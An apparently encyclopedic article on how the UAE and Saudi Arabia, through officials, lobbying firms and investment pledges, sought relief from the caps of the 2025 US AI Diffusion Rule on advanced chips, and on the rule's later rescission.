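# UAE and Saudi lobbying against the chip caps in the US AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

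## What the chip caps meant for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US government issued a rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Most people call it the diffusion rule, after its formal title, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was written by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The chips train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known of them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which were both investing heavily in AI, fell into the middle group of countries, for which BIS set fixed ceilings. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but never had to because the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before that date.

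Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. MGX is an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund that invests in AI, including in a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, the Saudi state AI company. Humain launched on 12 May 2025, three days before the rule's compliance date, so the earlier Saudi efforts to obtain chips came from ministries, PIF and people who later joined Humain.

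### Licences from 2023, and the worry about China

The US already controlled AI chip sales to both countries before the Diffusion Rule. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed a new US licence requirement for some sales of its A100 and H100 data-centre chips, including sales to some Middle Eastern countries. Nvidia did not say which ones, according to Inquirer Business' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD*. In October Nvidia (2023) named Saudi Arabia and the UAE in a filing about a broader rule. From 17 November 2023, anyone shipping such chips to either country needed an export licence, which is case-by-case US permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer.

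US export rules sort countries into lettered groups. The chip controls had applied to China and Macau until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It exempted only countries that were also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. The UAE was in D:4 and in neither favoured group, as the law firm Kelley Drye told exporters in *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*.

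BIS cited diversion as its reason for the caps. According to public reporting, Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries or used data centres outside China. The agency wanted to close these channels in third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC".

BIS's policy was to presume approval of licences for countries outside the arms-embargo group, unless the buyer or its parent company was Chinese. Licences still seem to have been scarce. In a later account of its investments in the UAE, Microsoft described itself as one of the few companies to obtain them under Biden.

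Much of the concern about the UAE was over G42, which had Chinese investments and ran Chinese hardware in its data centres. G42's April 2024 deal with Microsoft became the model for granting access in exchange for security terms. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Fortune, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024). The two companies also signed what Microsoft (2024) called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement on security, trade compliance and responsible AI, which they developed in close consultation with both governments. G42 reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware (Georgia Adamson, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*, 2025). The White House liked the arrangement because it pushed out Huawei, the Chinese technology company (Lim, *The White House explains why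 it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024).

In return, the UAE got computing power under American management. Microsoft used its licences to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, and it had to meet the licences' security conditions.

The argument over G42 continued after the deal. Adamson cites a Bloomberg report from July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had passed to Lunate, an investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. Republican lawmakers warned that month that chip shipments to the UAE could give China indirect access to American technology. In February 2025, Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund that owns a minority stake in G42, accompanied a delegation of 140 senior Emirati officials to China to discuss investment. However, Emirati officials had privately told researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank,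 that it was appropriate to break with China in AI in exchange for working with the United States. This evidence bears on how far Washington could trust G42, but none of it shows that a controlled chip reached China through the UAE.

These details concern the UAE. For Saudi Arabia, BIS gave a general reason in 2023, diversion through third countries, and much less is on record about how Washington assessed individual Saudi buyers.

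### The rule step by step

The diffusion rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to every country and sorted countries into three groups, commonly called "tiers", by how BIS would treat applications. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in those countries could receive chips there without a licence. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, for which BIS would deny applications by default. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2.

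The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) set a national cap of 790,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) for each Tier 2 country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. TPP measures a chip's computing power, based on how many operations it performs per second and the length of the numbers it handles. BIS would presume approval up to the cap, and its policy was to deny anything beyond it. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, so Microsoft's existing stock in the UAE would not have used any of the allowance.

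A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, if it gave Washington assurances. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these assurances as agreements to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States.

Small orders were exempt from the cap, and a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The exemption loosened controls for universities and hospitals in Riyadh or Dubai, which under the 2023 rule had needed a licence for even a modest order of H100s.

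Large buyers could also get around the cap by becoming one of two kinds of validated end user. BIS approves these companies in advance to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

- **Universal** status was open only to companies based in Tier 1. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. It could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
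- **National** status was open to companies from Tier 2 as well, and each approval covered one country. The allowance rose by the quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP at the start of 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027.

Chips for approved companies of either kind did not count against the host country's cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in a set of questions and answers, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Without further permission, these validated end users could not train the most advanced closed models in a Tier 2 country, though they could run them there for customers.

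For a company like G42, the conditions for national status mattered more than the allowance. BIS would approve a Tier 2 applicant only if the applicant's government had an arrangement with Washington. The applicant, with its parents and subsidiaries, had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese producers. It had to follow US limits on investment in Chinese technology as though it were American, and to report joint ventures with Chinese entities and all but the smallest Chinese ownership stakes in the company. BIS would also look for Chinese influence over its owners and managers. G42 had done part of this work for the Microsoft deal. BIS never had to decide whether Lunate, a separate vehicle under the same chairman, would have counted against G42.

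### From TPP to chips

The White House put the small-order exemption at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025) identifies as Nvidia H100s. The exemption's limit was 26,900,000 TPP, or about 15,800 TPP per H100. At that rate, the national cap of 790,000,000 TPP comes to 50,000 H100s, the same figure given by the White House and by the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Because the cap limited computing power rather than the number of chips, a country that bought newer, faster models would have reached it with fewer of them.

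Adamson estimates that each gigawatt of AI data centre capacity needs hundreds of thousands of chips. The table uses 300,000 per gigawatt as an illustrative figure.

| Route | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s | Share of a 300,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | under 1% |
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| National cap with a government agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 | 33% |
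| National validated end user, by 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 107% |
| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total | 70,000 per million owned | 23% per million owned |

If G42 had planned a site of that size in Abu Dhabi, the chips it could buy for itself under ordinary licences would have filled at most a sixth of the building by the end of 2027, even if no other licensed buyer in the UAE had used any of the national cap. An agreement between the US and UAE governments would have raised that to a third. G42 planned tens of gigawatts of capacity worldwide.

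An American company with universal status would not have drawn on the UAE's cap. Its limit there would have been 7% of its own worldwide total, so the limit would have risen as it built more at home. A company with a million H100s worldwide could have put 70,000 in the UAE, more than the country's entire basic allowance, and other American companies could have done the same. The White House expected the 7% share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise read the rule as letting American companies continue to make large investments in most of the world without case-by-case licences, while keeping most computing power in the United States and its closest partners.

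With national status, G42 could have installed 320,000 H100s by 2027. An American company would have needed more than 4.5 million worldwide to install as many in one Tier 2 country. The caps would therefore have restricted G42 most while it lacked approval, which depended on its record with China and on an agreement that only the UAE and US governments could make. Saudi Arabia faced the same limits, and a PIF-owned company would have needed the same approval from BIS and the same kind of agreement between Riyadh and Washington.

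### The case for the caps and the objections

One of the two arguments Biden's officials made was about where the most powerful AI gets built. The White House wrote that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The size of the national validated end user's allowance followed from this aim. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, officials set it so that a company could train a model about twelve months behind the leading edge.

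The other argument was about China. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told an audience at CSIS that the chip controls were all about impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies, Cody Combs reported in *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms*. This argument supports security conditions and audits more directly than it supports a cap. A cap on a country's total purchases limits how many chips could be diverted, but it restricts buyers who would never divert a chip as much as those who might.

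American companies objected strongly to the rule. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass". A source at the company told Combs, who wrote *US chip export 'AI diffusion' rules are under the microscope*, that the rule would make it harder for countries such as the UAE to build capacity for uses unrelated to frontier AI, like health care and scientific research. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued that the caps were low enough for Huawei to take the markets that American suppliers could not fill. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasted this with the view that Huawei had struggled to make high-performance AI chips at scale. Combs's article also summarised a CSIS report covering both Gulf states, in which analysts judged that the rule would probably be a net negative for Tier 2 countries with many data centres in development.

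The Gulf governments' own objections are harder to quote. Adamson mentions a "severe backlash" from governments and technology companies but does not name the governments. The Emirati officials she quotes discuss China, not the caps. The UAE's minister for AI said the country had to be "careful with who we work with" and aligned itself with the United States. This answered Washington's worry about diversion and was, in effect, an argument for better terms.

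## What lobbyists for the two governments disclosed

US law makes paid lobbyists for foreign governments report whom they contact, so the UAE's lobbying firms left a more detailed record than its officials did. The UAE embassy's main law firm asked for dozens of meetings about AI in early 2025, before the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule. The firm's entries for the UAE don't mention the rule or its caps. The Saudi record is much thinner, and the filings by firms working for PIF show no lobbying on the caps.

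### How the reporting works

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires many people who try to influence US policy for foreign clients to register with the Justice Department. An agent must register within ten days of taking on a client and attach any written contract. Every six months, the agent must file a further statement under penalty of perjury, and anyone can read these statements online. In them, the agent describes its services and lists its fees, spending and political donations. It also lists its "political activities", which include attempts to influence American officials or the public on US policy, and gives the date, name, method and purpose for each contact.

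The stated purpose of a contact is usually a few words long. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), for example, lists an event on 28 March with Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee that oversees export controls. The law firm logged Mast on that date for three clients, giving the purpose as "bilateral relations" for the UAE and Uzbekistan and "regional issues" for Morocco. FARA does not require an agent to record what anyone said at a meeting or what the client wanted.

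FARA filings leave out the ambassador's own calls and Sheikh Tahnoon's visit to Washington in March 2025, because diplomats and visiting officials do not have to register. The law also exempts some legal and commercial work. Gilliland & McKinney, a small firm working for the UAE embassy, reported $192,825 in receipts in its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) and labelled $51,470 of that, more than a quarter, as legal fees for services it did not have to register. The firm did not have to say which contacts, if any, those fees paid for.

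The reports also arrive late. Akin Gump filed on 30 July 2025, eleven weeks after the US government announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, so nobody could have used that filing to learn whom the firm was contacting while the rule's future was still undecided.

FARA exempts a foreign company's lobbyists if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the 1995 law that covers ordinary lobbying in Washington, unless a foreign government or political party is the main beneficiary of their work. Lobbyists registered under that act file quarterly reports that give the specific issues, the agencies and chambers of Congress contacted, and a rounded figure for fees or spending, but not the dates of meetings or the names of officials. A company like G42 could therefore have disclosed that it lobbied on the diffusion rule without identifying anyone it met. Its lobbyists would first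 have had to show that the UAE government was not the main beneficiary, which is harder for a company chaired by the country's national security adviser. MGX, as a state-backed fund, would have had the same difficulty.

### "AI and MGX"

The UAE embassy was a registered client of Akin Gump in the first half of 2025, and the firm's log for the embassy includes contacts about G42 and MGX. Neither company was a registered client of the firm during that period.

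The firm wrote that it "conducted outreach and advised" the embassy on many subjects, including "U.S. sanctions and export controls policy developments", the Abraham Accords, military cooperation, cybersecurity and the influence of Middle Eastern media on American politics. The wording does not separate outreach from advice, so the firm may have lobbied officials on export controls, or only told the embassy what those officials were doing.

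The contact log is more specific about AI. Between 29 January and 25 March, Akin Gump logged 63 emails asking for meetings "to discuss priorities and insights related to AI and MGX". It sent at least 35 of them between 18 and 25 March, around the time of Sheikh Tahnoon's visit. The emails went to far fewer than 63 offices, because the firm often wrote to several people in one office, such as Representative Jay Obernolte's chief of staff, his scheduler and a legislative aide.

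Many of the offices belonged to the leaders of committees with a say over technology, China or foreign investment:

- **Senate intelligence committee:** Tom Cotton, the chairman, and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat.
- **Senate commerce committee:** Ted Cruz, the chairman, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat.
- **House science committee:** Brian Babin, the chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, as well as the committee's own staff.
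- **House select committee on China:** John Moolenaar, the chairman, and the committee's policy director.
- **House foreign affairs committee:** Brian Mast, the chairman.
- **House financial services committee:** the committee's policy director.

The firm made at least one request to the White House, writing to James Goyer in the Office of Public Liaison on 4 March. The UAE log lists nobody as working at BIS or elsewhere in the Commerce Department, although BIS is the agency that would have to rescind the rule.

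The requests led to few recorded meetings. Akin Gump logged four on "AI and MGX" on 24 March and one on 25 March. The actual number may be lower, since the firm often made a separate entry for each person at a meeting. After 25 March, no UAE entry lists AI as its purpose until June. In the seven weeks before the withdrawal, the embassy's logged business was mostly visits by defence and foreign ministry delegations and meetings for the ambassador.

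"AI and MGX" could plausibly mean that the firm was introducing an investor. The first emails went out eight days after the launch of the OpenAI data-centre plan that MGX was helping to fund, and the House financial services committee deals with the screening of foreign investment. The phrase could instead mean that the conversations were partly about chips. Mast's committee oversees export controls, and a meeting about Emirati AI in March 2025 could easily have turned to how many chips the UAE was allowed to buy. A lawmaker who saw MGX as a valuable investor in the United States might also be less inclined to defend a cap on the UAE.

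Akin Gump reported that its political action committee gave $2,500 to Representative Darin LaHood's campaign in February and $1,500 to Warner's in March, and it contacted both offices about MGX. The donations do not establish a link to that work, because the firm gave its own money and also gave to dozens of other lawmakers while working for many other clients.

### What the embassy paid

The embassy paid Akin Gump $2,348,627.27 in 15 payments between 24 March and 27 June. AI was only part of the work, and the firm did not divide the money by subject, so the total should not be read as spending on chip lobbying. About two dozen of the firm's entries for the embassy concern a "Healthy Kidney" run in Miami. Others concern a trade mission to Texas and, in June, a Senate resolution against arms sales to the UAE.

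The front part of the filing gives a much larger total, $6,322,192.48, because it covers all of the firm's registered foreign clients and counts the UAE money twice. Akin Gump entered the same 15 payments again under PIF, with the UAE embassy still named as the payer, which looks like a clerical error. Without the repeated entries, the total for all clients is $3,973,565.21, and the filing shows no payments from PIF.

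### The Swiss comparison

Switzerland, which was also in Tier 2, hired the same firm, Akin Gump, which registered the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs as a client on 12 March 2025. The firm described the work as advice and advocacy aimed at "changing the 'tier' status of the Swiss Confederation under U.S. export control law".

Seven entries in the Swiss contact log also mention the diffusion rule, with stated purposes such as "Discuss Swiss position on the AI Diffusion Rule". One records a call on 30 April, two weeks before the rule's withdrawal. The firm also asked for meetings between Swiss officials and staff of the House foreign affairs and Senate commerce committees. Switzerland paid $104,937.94 in the half-year, less than a twentieth of what the UAE embassy paid, and the engagement ended on 30 June.

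When another client wanted a different tier, the firm reported it, but it reported no such request for the UAE in the same filing and over the same months. Agents filling out the FARA form are supposed to describe "in full detail" the policies they tried to influence, so a request to lift the caps would have belonged there. This omission is fairly good evidence that the caps were not the stated purpose of the UAE meetings.

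It is weaker evidence about what people discussed. The Swiss had hired the firm for one task, which was easy to name. The UAE embassy had a broad, continuing contract, and many of its entries are as vague as "bilateral relations" or "regional issues". Such an entry could cover a conversation that began with MGX and moved on to chip licences. The most likely explanation is that Akin Gump was promoting the UAE as a partner in AI and left any direct request about the caps to Emirati officials, who did not have to report it.

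### G42 in Congress, June 2025

Akin Gump's clearest work for a chip buyer came a month after the US withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 June the firm logged four emails about "AI policy and meetings", and that month it also wrote to congressional staff about an upcoming visit by a G42 delegation.

The firm then logged six meetings on 17 June. Five, about G42 and the embassy, were with staff of the Senate intelligence committee, including two people the firm listed as staff directors. The sixth was with staff of the House select committee on China "to discuss G-42". As with the March meetings, several entries may describe the same meeting.

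The caps were gone by the time of these meetings, but chips for the UAE still needed export licences. G42 seems to have chosen the two committees because their staff were among the people most likely to object to those licences, given the company's past ties to China. The meetings could have helped G42 obtain licences, but they came too late to affect the decision to withdraw the rule.

### The embassy's other firms

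Gilliland & McKinney worked for the embassy through Akin Gump's contract. The firm said it advised on subjects including "sanctions and export control compliance and programs". It did not report trying to change sanctions or export controls. In late March and early April it emailed House offices, most of them Democratic, to set up meetings with embassy staff. It logged ten meetings between 3 and 10 April, all on "bilateral trade and investment issues", and did not mention AI or chips in its record of any contact.

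Arms sales took up much more of the third firm's time. American Defense International's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) mostly covers weapons transfers, resolutions in Congress to block them, allegations that the UAE supported a militia in Sudan, and a trip to the UAE by Representative Adam Smith. The firm also gave an unusually full list of subjects for a meeting between the ambassador and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, shortly before Trump's visit to the Gulf. The list includes the Houthis in Yemen, American forces at an Emirati air base, arms sales, Emirati investment in the United States and trade policy, but not chips or AI. The embassy would probably have raised the caps with the Speaker if they had been its main request to Congress that spring.

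American Defense International did record two contacts related to AI, on 23 and 25 July, when it emailed the office of Senator Andy Kim about a meeting with the ambassador and Core42, G42's cloud-computing subsidiary. Like the June meetings, these contacts came after the rule's withdrawal.

The embassy's trade office also paid for a publicity campaign called "UAE Preferred", which presented Emirati investment as a source of jobs and growth in individual American states. Wael Soliman's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) describes how he coordinated the campaign's newsletters, website and 50 state-level reports on trade with the UAE. His entries do not mention chips, though the campaign made the same general case for the UAE as an investor.

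| Registrant | Six months ending | Received | Logged contacts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akin Gump | June 2025 | $2,348,627 | 63 requests and five meetings on "AI and MGX" by 25 March; G42 meetings in June |
| Gilliland & McKinney | April 2025 | $192,825 | None |
| American Defense International | July 2025 | $330,000 | Two emails about Core42 in July |
| Soliman | July 2025 | $153,476 | None |

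Adding up the column would overstate what the UAE spent, because some of the same money appears in two firms' filings. Akin Gump paid American Defense International on the embassy's behalf, and the $760,648.95 that Akin Gump reported spending on the account includes consultant fees. The reporting periods also differ.

### Saudi Arabia

PIF's American firms reported very little. Akin Gump described its task for the fund as dealing with Congress and the executive branch, "as necessary", about congressional inquiries related to PIF. It reported "No Political Activity" for January to June 2025, and its work for PIF ended on 30 June.

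FTI Consulting, a communications firm, handled publicity. On 12 May, the day Humain launched, Kelsey OMalia (2025) of FTI emailed the press release, under the heading *FYI*, to someone preparing for Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia. According to the press release, Humain would bring together Saudi data-centre projects and "procure hardware". It did not mention American export rules. The US withdrew the Diffusion Rule the next day. In November another FTI employee, Nora Surbey (2025), sent an email headed *Follow-up on PIF* that listed Humain's new agreements with Nvidia and other American companies. OMalia and Surbey promoted Humain in these emails but did not ask for a change in policy.

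A third firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, reported a new contract with PIF in October 2025. Brownstein's *Exhibit B* (2025), the FARA form for agreements with clients, describes the work as "education and advocacy" before the federal government on the fund's actual or possible transactions. Those could include chip purchases, but the form does not name any. The contract began on 12 October, five months after the rule's withdrawal. It updated an earlier agreement between Brownstein and PIF, but the form lists no earlier contacts. Some details of the work may stay private, because Brownstein agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep its communications under attorney-client privilege, though both sides accepted that FARA might require the firm to detail its activities.

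These filings show no Saudi lobbying on the caps, but they cover PIF and not the Saudi embassy, whose firms file separately. Saudi ministers could also have raised the caps directly with American officials, and FARA would not have required them to report it.

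## Direct pressure on Washington and the withdrawal of the rule

In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon took the UAE's case for more chips directly to President Trump. After two days of meetings in Washington, he dined with Trump and senior officials on 18 March. Adamson writes that wider access to American AI chips was a top priority of the trip. On 21 March the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion over the next decade in American AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. US government sources described the pledge as a direct result of Tahnoon's meeting with Trump.

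Emirati officials also discussed the chip export policy with the White House during the visit, according to *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025). Combs writes for The National, an Abu Dhabi-owned newspaper, while Adamson works at CSIS and argued against rushing chips to the UAE, so the agreement between their accounts makes them somewhat more credible. Neither account specifies what Sheikh Tahnoon requested. He could have wanted the rule withdrawn, a better tier for the UAE or faster licences, and Washington could have granted either of the last two while keeping the caps for other countries.

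The pledge, which was not a contract, comes to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. In April it was still unclear whether the UAE would get more chips in return, but Adamson expected it to use the pledge as leverage. Trump had not yet taken an explicit position on the diffusion rule, so the UAE had until mid-May to persuade him to rescind it or change the country's status. Adamson published this argument a month before the rule was withdrawn, so the outcome could not have shaped it.

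Sheikh Tahnoon had already met Secretary of State Marco Rubio in Abu Dhabi on 19 February. A photo caption in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) records the meeting but not its subject.

Saudi Arabia made its pledge earlier, in January, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Trump by phone that the kingdom wanted to expand its investment and trade with the United States by $600 billion over four years. Trump publicly asked for $1 trillion. The offer covered the whole economic relationship. It is much less clear whether Saudi ministers raised the chip caps with American officials that spring, so most of what follows about Gulf pressure concerns the UAE.

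### The American companies' campaign

American technology companies attacked the rule in public, but the Gulf governments mostly did not. In late February Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and a member of G42's board, published a post urging Trump to change it. Combs's *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions* quotes Smith as writing that Tier 2 customers now worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power from American suppliers. Smith also warned that the rule would help China spread its AI technology, as China had done with its 5G telecoms technology a decade earlier.

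Nvidia had objected since January, when Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, complained that officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump early in the year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, also attended. A source at Nvidia told Combs that much of the conversation was about "strengthening US technology and AI leadership", which does not establish whether they discussed the caps.

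The companies also had a formal channel in the White House's request for public ideas for an AI action plan, due by 15 March. An Nvidia policy director later said the company had made full use of it. The US-UAE Business Council, which promotes trade between the two countries, encouraged its members to comment too. When Combs asked about the UAE's own view, a source familiar with its AI plans replied that the American industry's criticism "speaks for itself". The UAE had little need to argue against the rule in public while Microsoft and Nvidia were doing so.

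The companies and the Gulf states both wanted the caps removed, but they differed over who should control the chips. Abu Dhabi wanted a company of its own to have them, while Nvidia could sell to either Microsoft or G42. Microsoft rents out computing power, and as a universal validated end user it could have built data centres in the UAE outside the national cap while G42 waited for its own approval. The rule would therefore have made G42 more dependent on an American partner, even as it limited how much that partner could build.

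An exemption or a bilateral agreement could have satisfied the UAE, but Nvidia had customers across Tier 2 and stood to gain from lifting the limits everywhere. Not every American AI company wanted weaker controls. In their comments on the action plan, Google and Anthropic asked the government to give BIS enough resources to enforce them.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, rejected the commercial complaint at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in April. He said Nvidia had "done just fine" because demand for AI chips was so high, and that Chinese chips had not caught up in quality or processing power. When a company can sell every chip it makes, a cap on sales to the UAE mostly sends chips to other buyers. But the caps had not yet applied to anyone, so Nvidia's results could not show their effect. Buchanan's point also does little to answer Microsoft, which worried about losing the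 confidence of customers in Tier 2.

### Two weeks of signals

On 29 April Reuters reported that officials were considering replacing the tiers with agreements between governments. Within days Bloomberg reported a possible exception that would let Nvidia sell more freely to the UAE, and the Emirati embassy in Washington linked to the story on its website. Huang told reporters in Washington that any new rule had to recognise that the world "has changed fundamentally". He cited the progress of Huawei and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

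An unnamed source told Combs that the Reuters report matched what US officials had been telling the UAE, according to *White House considers lifting AI chip restrictions for the UAE*. Those officials had not promised anything specific. If the source was right, the UAE was hearing privately about possible replacements for the rule while American exporters were still preparing to comply with it. This account rests on that one source, cited in an Abu Dhabi-owned paper.

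Senator Ted Cruz said at a commerce committee hearing on 8 May that Trump had confirmed he would rescind the rule (TechTarget, *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*). BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement (quoted in Jenner & Block, *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

The formal announcement came on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Riyadh. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave three objections: the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who now ran the bureau, told its officials not to enforce the rule. The same announcement introduced guidance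 on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models, and on ways to prevent diversion.

### What the announcement changed in law

BIS said it would publish a new rule to formalise the rescission. Until then, the diffusion rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Commerce also described the rescission inconsistently, as "announced" in the web version of the press release and "initiated" in the PDF, which was dated a day earlier.

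A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce was acting as though it had already rescinded it. Commerce argued that it had only begun the rescission process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but it found that the decision not to enforce was final and was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

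Withdrawing the rule removed its fixed caps on chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the older licence requirement still applied to both countries. BIS officials could now approve any number of chips, or none, at their discretion, which made good relations with the White House more valuable to both governments. The diffusion rule had also exempted small orders, so a university in Riyadh or Dubai stood to lose that exemption.

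The diffusion rule had also absorbed part of the older controls into its own worldwide licence requirement, so exporters could not easily tell which parts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still enforced. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which BIS issued on 31 May 2026, confirmed that companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country still needed a licence wherever they were located. BIS still required licences for chips going to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026).

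Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to issue the promised replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). BIS rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would, as part of a wider rule on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced".

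The November rule restored the earlier licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also kept a few parts of the diffusion rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. Saudi Arabia remains in D:4, so its buyers still need licences. The UAE left that group in July 2026.

### The World Liberty and Binance deals

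Sheikh Tahnoon also invested in a Trump family business. On 16 January 2025, three days after BIS issued the diffusion rule and four days before Trump took office, two of his lieutenants signed a contract to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Both men held posts at G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase about a year later, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Fortune (2026).

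Political Wire's *‘Spy Sheikh’ Bought Secret Stake in Trump Company* (2026) quotes the Journal's report that Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the company. The buyers were to pay half the money up front, including $187 million to Trump family entities. At least $31 million was due to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy.

The other transaction involved MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. MGX had agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. In early May 2025, Witkoff's son Zach told a conference in Dubai that MGX would pay with World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each token and can keep the interest on its reserves until someone redeems the token. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn World Liberty about $80 million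 a year for as long as Binance held the tokens.

The New York Times investigated these ties in September 2025 and, according to Business Standard's *A tale of two deals*, reported that Steve Witkoff had argued for giving the UAE access to chips while both families stood to gain from the stablecoin deal. A federal ethics rule bars officials from taking part in matters that might benefit them or their families, and some of Trump's staff worried about the overlap. Two weeks after Zach Witkoff's announcement, the White House agreed to let the UAE have advanced chips.

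Critics infer that Sheikh Tahnoon enriched the president's family and got chips in return. *'Incredible Corruption'*, from the progressive outlet Common Dreams, quotes one of them as saying that, if true, this would be "the largest public corruption scandal in the history of the United States". But the Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, according to the text World Trade Scanner republished as *Abu Dhabi Gets Nvidia Chips while Trump Co Lands $2bn Crypto Investment*.

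A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that any link between the stake purchase and chips was "100% false". Trump denied knowing about the purchase. "My sons are handling that — my family is handling it," he told reporters on 2 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). Neither the spokesperson nor Trump disputed the sale itself in these statements. The business relationship has since grown, and by August 2026 Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49% of the holding company World Liberty had set up to obtain a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

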